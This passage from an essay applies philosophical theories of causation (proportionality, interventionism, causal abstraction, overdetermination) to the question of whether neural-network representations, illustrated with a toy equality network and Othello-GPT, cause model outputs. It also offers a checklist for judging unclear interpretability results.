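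They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. This produced 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The result of Bennett's test depends on which of the two algorithms we choose. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1", then checks that both hold. The other computes "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", then checks whether either holds. Suppose the original input is (1, 0), and we replace the hidden state with the one from (0, 1). The output is still 1. If R is "at least one input is 1", we have kept the representation and changed its realiser, which supports R-without-A. If R is "only the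 first is 1", the same edit has removed the representation. Perfect accuracy for both algorithms gives no reason to prefer either description.

The number of explanations grew with network size. As hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

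Searching large networks this way is infeasible, but Méloux and colleagues did examine the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since including one more unit doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong. They suggest instead that an explanation should account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and be tested against several criteria. Another option is to accept multiple explanations when the goal is only prediction or control. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats causal abstraction as necessary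 for a valid interpretation, but holds that other frameworks are needed to complement it.

### A checklist for unclear results

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this mainly to unsettled terminology. For Bennett's test, the following checks help to distinguish a vacuous result from an underpowered one, which rests on too few cases, and from an artefact of the method:

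1. **Is the "if" part possible?** Write down the readout map before editing anything, including which patterns it covers. If no pattern satisfies the "if" part of the conditional, the result is vacuous and more data will not change it. If the reason is only that the map excludes patterns no input produces, say so.
2. **How many natural inputs satisfy it?** Count them for each cell of the two-by-two design. If there are few or none, the natural evidence is underpowered. Report the counts and the upper limit on the failure rate.
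3. **Does the result depend on an unnatural state?** Look for units that are active after the edit but inactive on all natural inputs. Where possible, repeat the edit using natural patterns with the same representation. If the result changes, as it does between (5, 5) and (0, 0), it was probably an artefact of the edited state.
4. **Does it hold in other contexts?** Repeat the edit with different remainders and different surrounding text. A result that reverses may reflect an effect of the edit that the first context concealed.
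5. **Could the readout map be doing the work?** Fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, and test the original map on names or objects that it has not encountered. Success on the random network or failure on the new inputs suggests an artefact of the fitting.
6. **Would another map give a different answer?** Repeat the analysis with maps that fit the natural inputs equally well. If they disagree, find an input that separates them, or report that the evidence does not determine which representation is being tested.

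## Attributing the cause when the test gives no answer

A result can pass all these checks and still leave the cause undecided. For the hand-built equality network on the input (1, 0, 0, 0), Bennett's condition rules out overdetermination. But the cause of the output might still be the representation "the first two inputs differ", the activation pattern (1, 0), which is one of the two patterns that realise it, or both. Choosing between these options requires a further principle about causes.

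### Proportionality

Yablo's principle of proportionality favours "the first two inputs differ" over (1, 0), just as it favours red over crimson as the cause of the bird's pecking. It also rules out causes that are too general, such as "the first two inputs have some pattern or other", because (0, 0) fits that description too and would not have given the same output.

This result depends on how we describe the behaviour. Suppose the network receives (5, 2, 0, 0), so that the first pair is (3, 0) and the output is 0.03. If we keep the second pair at (0, 0) and consider only patterns that inputs can produce, two descriptions of the same output give two different causes:

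| Behaviour | Patterns of the first pair that would produce it | Proportional cause |
|---|---|---|
| The output is positive | Any pattern with unequal values | The first two inputs differ |
| The output is 0.03 | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | The first two inputs are 3 apart |

The pair (3, 0) is never the proportional cause, however finely we describe the output, because the next layer receives only the sum of the two units. In trained networks, the proportional cause usually does depend on how finely we describe the output. For example, Othello-GPT will probably assign slightly different probabilities to D3 in two games where it predicts that move. The proportional cause may be the represented board if the behaviour is predicting D3, but it will be something much closer to the exact activations if the behaviour is giving D3 one exact probability.

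A defender can reply that the exact probability for D3 and the prediction of D3 are different effects, so it is unsurprising that they have different causes. Weslake mentions a similar strategy for minds, on which mental and physical causes each have effects that we identify in the corresponding terms. But an activation pattern that guarantees an exact probability for D3 also guarantees the prediction of D3, so the activations are still sufficient for the effect that the defender attributes to the representation.

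A defender of proportionality could go further and deny that an exact pattern is a cause at all, because it is too specific. The output would then have only one cause. *Overdetermination and Causal Connections* reports an objection from the philosopher Vaassen. Whether or not we call the pattern a cause, it still guarantees the output, given the weights and the rest of the layer. Two states therefore still each guarantee the output, and we can still ask why there are two. Proportionality is a good guide to which cause to mention, but it doesn't rule out the other candidate.

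### Interventionism and the problem of holding the realiser fixed

James Woodward's interventionism defines causes by what an ideal experiment would reveal. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while we hold fixed the variables that are not on the path from X to Y. An intervention on X has to meet four requirements:

- It causes X to take some value.
- It overrides X's other causes.
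- It affects Y only through X.
- It is not correlated with any cause of Y that bypasses X.

The last requirement rules out confounding. If patients who receive a drug also eat better than the others, their recovery doesn't show that the drug works.

Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that these definitions prevent any higher-level state from causing what its realiser causes. Applied to the network, the argument runs:

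1. The representation is distinct from the activation pattern, and neither causes the other.
2. The activation pattern causes the output, so it does so by a route that does not include the representation.
3. Nothing can change the representation without changing the activation pattern.
4. Anything that changes the representation is therefore correlated with a cause of the output that bypasses the representation.
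5. So no intervention on the representation with respect to the output is possible, and the representation does not cause the output.

This argument doesn't assume that effects rarely have two sufficient causes or, as Weslake notes, that completeness holds. Leaving the activations out of the list of variables would not avoid the problem, because the fourth requirement covers every cause of Y, listed or not. If the argument is sound, replacing (1, 0) with (0, 0) intervenes on the activations and not on the representation, and the same is true of every experiment in which researchers edit a representation.

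Baumgartner does not accept the conclusion. He thinks it is a scientific question whether higher-level states have lower-level effects, and that a definition should not settle it in advance. He concludes that we must give up either Woodward's definitions or the claim that higher-level states are distinct from their realisers.

His paper replies to Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who defended higher-level causes on interventionist grounds. They say we should test whether X causes Y by holding fixed the common causes of X and Y, but not X's own realiser. Removing X while keeping its realiser is impossible, and they think it is also irrelevant to whether X has effects. That impossible situation is the "if" part of A-without-R. Bennett uses its impossibility to show that two causes do not overdetermine their effect, whereas Shapiro and Sober use it to dismiss an argument that X is not a cause.

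Baumgartner answers that they have quietly abandoned Woodward's theory. He constructs a weaker version that would suit them, which applies only where the required interventions are possible. This version blocks the argument, but if no intervention on the representation is possible, it counts "the representation caused the output" as neither true nor false, whereas people who believe in higher-level causes want that claim to be true.

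Woodward (2011) responds in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what we should hold fixed. His amendment exempts variables connected by supervenience. Weslake's detailed version requires that an experimenter could, in principle, set the variables in any one causal model to every combination of their values. Nobody can set the first pair to (1, 0) and the representation to "same", so no model may contain both the activation pattern and the representation. The third and fourth requirements then apply only to variables that can appear in the same model as the intervention, X and Y. The activation pattern therefore cannot confound an experiment on the representation, and changing (1, 0) to (0, 0) now counts as an intervention on the representation. The output falls from 0.01 to 0, so the representation is a cause.

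One might suspect that Weslake chose this rule to get the desired answer, but he gives independent reasons for it. One comes from Sober's work on theories in which causes raise the probability of their effects. To test R against a background that includes A, we would have to compare P(B | R, A) with

P(B | ¬R, A) = P(B, ¬R, A) / P(¬R, A)

The denominator is zero, so there is nothing to compare. Sober concludes that A cannot be part of the background. Another reason to leave A out is that for any variable, we can define others that determine it. If we had to hold all of those fixed, nothing would count as a cause. For example, we could not test the effect of a temperature in Celsius, because we would have to keep the temperature in Fahrenheit the same.

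The amended theory can count too many properties as causes. Whether the seventh decimal place of the first pair's sum is odd also depends on the activations alone. Changing (1, 0) to (0, 0.0000001) makes it odd and almost eliminates the output. Since some intervention on this property changes the output, it seems to be a cause. But changing (1, 0) to (1, 0.0000001) also makes the decimal place odd, and the output stays at almost exactly 0.01. Woodward's further condition, realisation independence, requires an intervention to have the same effect however one carries it out. The decimal-place property fails this condition. "Differ" meets it on ordinary inputs, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same output.

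### Does causal abstraction show that a representation is a cause?

Interpretability researchers often support causal claims with causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one. The simple model of the equality network is a circuit with two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they differ, and B₂ does the same for the last two. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. We get the circuit from the network by dropping the second layer, merging each pair of first-layer units into one variable, and then merging that variable's values into "same" and "differ". *Causal Abstraction* proves that dropping variables, merging variables and merging values are enough to build any alignment of this kind.

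The circuit is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. In symbols:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the circuit and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished, τ translates the network's values into the circuit's, and ω translates interventions. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the two procedures agree:

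| New pattern for the first pair | Intervene on the network, then translate | Translate, then intervene on the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | The output is 0.01, so C = 0 | B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, so C = 0 |
| (0, 0) | The output is 0, so C = 1 | B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1, so C = 1 |

The condition has a useful consequence. Suppose two interventions i and j put different realisers of the same representation into the network, so that ω(i) = ω(j). Then

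τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) = Run(H_ω(j)) = τ(Run(Lⱼ))

A successful abstraction therefore guarantees that all the realisers it covers lead to the same behaviour, at least at the level of detail τ describes. It also shows what happens when the representation changes, which conditional irrelevance alone does not. If the circuit's output depends on B₁, changing the representation in the network changes the behaviour.

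For interventionists, including Geiger and colleagues, that may be all it takes to be a cause. But someone who accepts Baumgartner's argument can agree with every row of the table and still deny that the representation is a cause. They can say that each experiment changes the activations and that the circuit correctly summarises the results. Causal abstraction doesn't refute this view, because using ω already assumes the point in dispute, that changing the activations is an intervention on the representation.

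Even a successful abstraction does not settle which representation matters. The second circuit for the equality task stores whether the first pair matches and whether the two relations agree, and it translates exactly into the first circuit. But if we hold each circuit's other variable fixed, changing whether the first pair matches changes the output only in the first circuit. Two faithful descriptions of one network can therefore differ on whether a variable affects the output, because a different variable is held fixed in each.

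We could require more of an explanation than agreement under a translation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes explanations that match a model's outputs from those that also match its intermediate activations, layer by layer. The stricter standard could count against an algorithm whose variables don't appear in the network's computation, but it could not help us choose between "differ" and (1, 0), since both are present in the same units at the same time.

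### Why both can be causes

Weslake rejects the assumption, made so far, that there must be a single cause. On the amended definition, a variable causes an effect if it does so in at least one correct model. The activation pattern is a sufficient cause of the output in one model, and the representation is a cause in another. The two models are consistent about what would happen, so both can be correct. The exclusion principle implies that the second model cannot be correct if the first is, so the principle is false.

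Weslake also questions the requirement that the representation be sufficient for the output on its own. Philosophers who press the exclusion problem say that a complete physical cause leaves nothing for the mental cause to contribute. But if the physical cause were incomplete, the mental cause would only have to add what was missing. Most causes in the sciences are sufficient only given the circumstances, as "differ" is sufficient when the last two inputs match.

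His argument doesn't help dualists. If mental and physical variables could vary independently, one model could contain both. Changing the mental variable in that model while holding the physical one fixed would have no effect. Bennett also aims to solve the problem for physicalists but not for dualists.

Content that depends on a network's training or surroundings raises the same problem for Weslake's argument. The activations can then occur without the representation, so one model can include both as variables, and in that model the representation makes no difference to the behaviour. Weslake replies that a different model can hold the surroundings fixed and leave out the activations. With the surroundings fixed, the representation can change only if the activations change, so the behaviour can change too. One such model is enough to make the representation a cause.

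Weslake then shows that this reply proves too much. The meanings of a pocket calculator's symbols depend on its physical state and on how people interpret it. If we hold the interpretation fixed, we can change the meanings only by changing the physical state, which can change the display. By the same reasoning, the meanings would cause the calculator's output, but Weslake follows the philosopher Michael Rescorla in denying that they do. Some arguments of this form reach the right answer, though, so we can't reject them all. Air consists of oxygen and other gases, and a struck match lights because of the oxygen. Changing the other gases makes no difference, but air still causes the match to light. This example also counts against realisation independence, because removing the oxygen has a different effect from removing the other gases.

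Weslake concludes that interventionists need to explain why minds are like the air and not like the calculator. Anyone who thinks that Othello-GPT's training games determine what its activations represent needs to explain the same thing about networks. The problem doesn't arise for "differ" in the equality network if the readout map depends only on the activations.

### Independent causal connections

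If both candidates are causes, we still need a reason to think that they don't overdetermine the output. *Overdetermination and Causal Connections* argues that to find one, we should ask whether each cause has its own connection to the effect. It criticises Bennett and others for asking instead how the two causes are related to each other.

In one of its examples, one sniper has orders to shoot on seeing a scarlet flag, and another on seeing a red flag. Someone waves a scarlet flag, and two bullets hit the victim at once. A flag cannot be scarlet without being red, so Bennett's condition implies that the flag's being scarlet and its being red do not overdetermine the death. Yet this looks as much like overdetermination as an ordinary firing squad does.

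A network can have the same structure. Keep the first pair of units, with inputs of 0 and 1, and let two later units respond to it:

u = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

v = h₁ + h₂

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − u − v)

| First pair | u | v | y | y with u disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit u responds only to the pattern (1, 0), while v responds to either realiser of "differ". When the first pair is (1, 0), either unit alone would be enough for an output of 1. Of Bennett's two conditionals, R-without-A is true and A-without-R is vacuous, as in the equality network. The test therefore can't distinguish a network with one route to the output from one with two.

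Under the proposed alternative, two causes do not overdetermine an effect if one "piggybacks" on the other, meaning that each of its connections to the effect depends on the other's connections. A rough check is to break one connection and see whether the other breaks as well. In the equality network, (1, 0) affects the output only through the sum h₁ + h₂. If we cut the link from h₁ to that sum, neither the pattern nor the representation affects the output for this input. In the new network, we can disconnect u, which responds specifically to (1, 0), and "differ" still produces the output through v.

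Defenders of the older accounts can say that u and v overdetermine the output, while the flag-like pair, (1, 0) and "differ", does not. The paper answers with an imaginary world in which two basic laws make a light turn green, one if it is scarlet after an even number of seconds and the other if it is red after a prime number of seconds. If the light is scarlet after two seconds, both laws apply, and there are no intermediate events that could be the overdetermining causes instead. That answer matters less for networks, where a researcher can usually find the intermediate units and test whether they are duplicates.

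The new condition is more permissive than Bennett's in one respect. Suppose training history helps to fix what Othello-GPT's activations represent. Both of Bennett's conditionals may then be true, but the content is connected to the output only through the activations. If the content's connection to the output depends on the activations' connection to it, the prediction is not overdetermined. The paper accepts a similar result for dualists, whose mental states might be connected to behaviour only through physical states.

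Piggybacking is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding overdetermination. When a rock breaks a window, each half of the rock may be heavy enough to have broken it alone, and nobody thinks a theory is extravagant for counting both halves as causes. The paper suggests that overdetermination is a reason to doubt a theory when the theory has no good explanation of why the causes converge on the same effect. A representation and its realiser converge for an obvious reason. But the account assumes that both are causes, so it answers the charge of redundancy without showing that the representation has any effect.

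### The reductive reply

The simplest answer is that the representation and its realiser are the same state on each occasion, so there is only one candidate cause. When the input is (1, 0, 0, 0), the state of representing "differ" is the first pair having the values (1, 0), and when the input is (0, 1, 0, 0), it is the first pair having the values (0, 1).

Baumgartner describes how the philosopher Jaegwon Kim reaches this view. Kim first defines a higher-level property by its causal role, then identifies each instance with whatever plays that role in that case. This removes the first step of Baumgartner's argument, since a state can't confound an experiment on itself. Kim doesn't think the method works for conscious experiences, because he doubts that a causal role can define them. That limit matters less here, since Harding and Yetman already define representations partly by how a network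 uses them.

Swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1) does not refute the reductive reply, which treats the swap as replacing one instance of "differ" with another. On this view, an instance cannot occur without its activation pattern, so a conditional that supposes it does is vacuous, like one that supposes Suzy's throw occurred without Suzy's throw. The R-without-A conditional is non-vacuously true only if R is the general kind of state, which either pattern can realise.

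But most researchers care about the general kind. Even if there was only one event, we can ask whether it produced the output because it was (1, 0) or because it was a case of "differ". On ordinary inputs, the patterns with a sum of 1 are exactly the patterns that realise "differ". A reductionist who says that the sum explains the output must therefore either identify the representation with the sum or explain how the two properties differ when they always occur together. In the first case, the reductionist is appealing to a more general property of the activations, and no longer to the single pattern that was supposed to exclude the representation.

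### When a representation has only one realiser

Suppose the network never receives an input whose first number is smaller than its second. The unit h₂ is then always 0, and "differ" has only one realiser, (1, 0). If the readout map covers only patterns that inputs can produce, the representation and the activation pattern cannot vary separately in either direction. The approaches that seemed to favour the representation now give different results:

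| Approach | Result for "differ" and (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | A tie, because neither is more specific than the other |
| Woodward's original definitions | Whichever we first assume to be a cause excludes the other |
| The amended definitions | Both are causes, in separate models |
| Causal abstraction | The two descriptions translate into each other without loss |
| Independent connections | No overdetermination, if neither has a route of its own |
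| The reductive reply | One state with two names |

The second row follows because Baumgartner's argument requires only a variable that we already accept as a cause and a second variable that cannot change without it. With several realisers, the activations can change while the representation stays the same, so the argument works only against the representation. With one realiser, neither can change without the other, so the argument works equally well against the activations. Someone who first assumed that "differ" causes the output could prove that (1, 0) does not.

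The independent-connections account is also harder to apply, because no later unit could respond to (1, 0) without responding to "differ", or to "differ" without responding to (1, 0). In the network with u and v, both units would now be active whenever the first two inputs differed. They would still duplicate each other, but there would be no reason to say that the activation pattern acts through u and the representation through v.

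The reductive reply gains the most, because its main difficulty was multiple realisation, which does not occur within this range of inputs. One state is a simpler hypothesis than two that always occur together, and no intervention within this range would give a different result if there were two. But the identity holds only for this range. If the network receives (0, 1, 0, 0) even once, "differ" occurs without (1, 0), so the general kind of state can no longer be identical to that one pattern.
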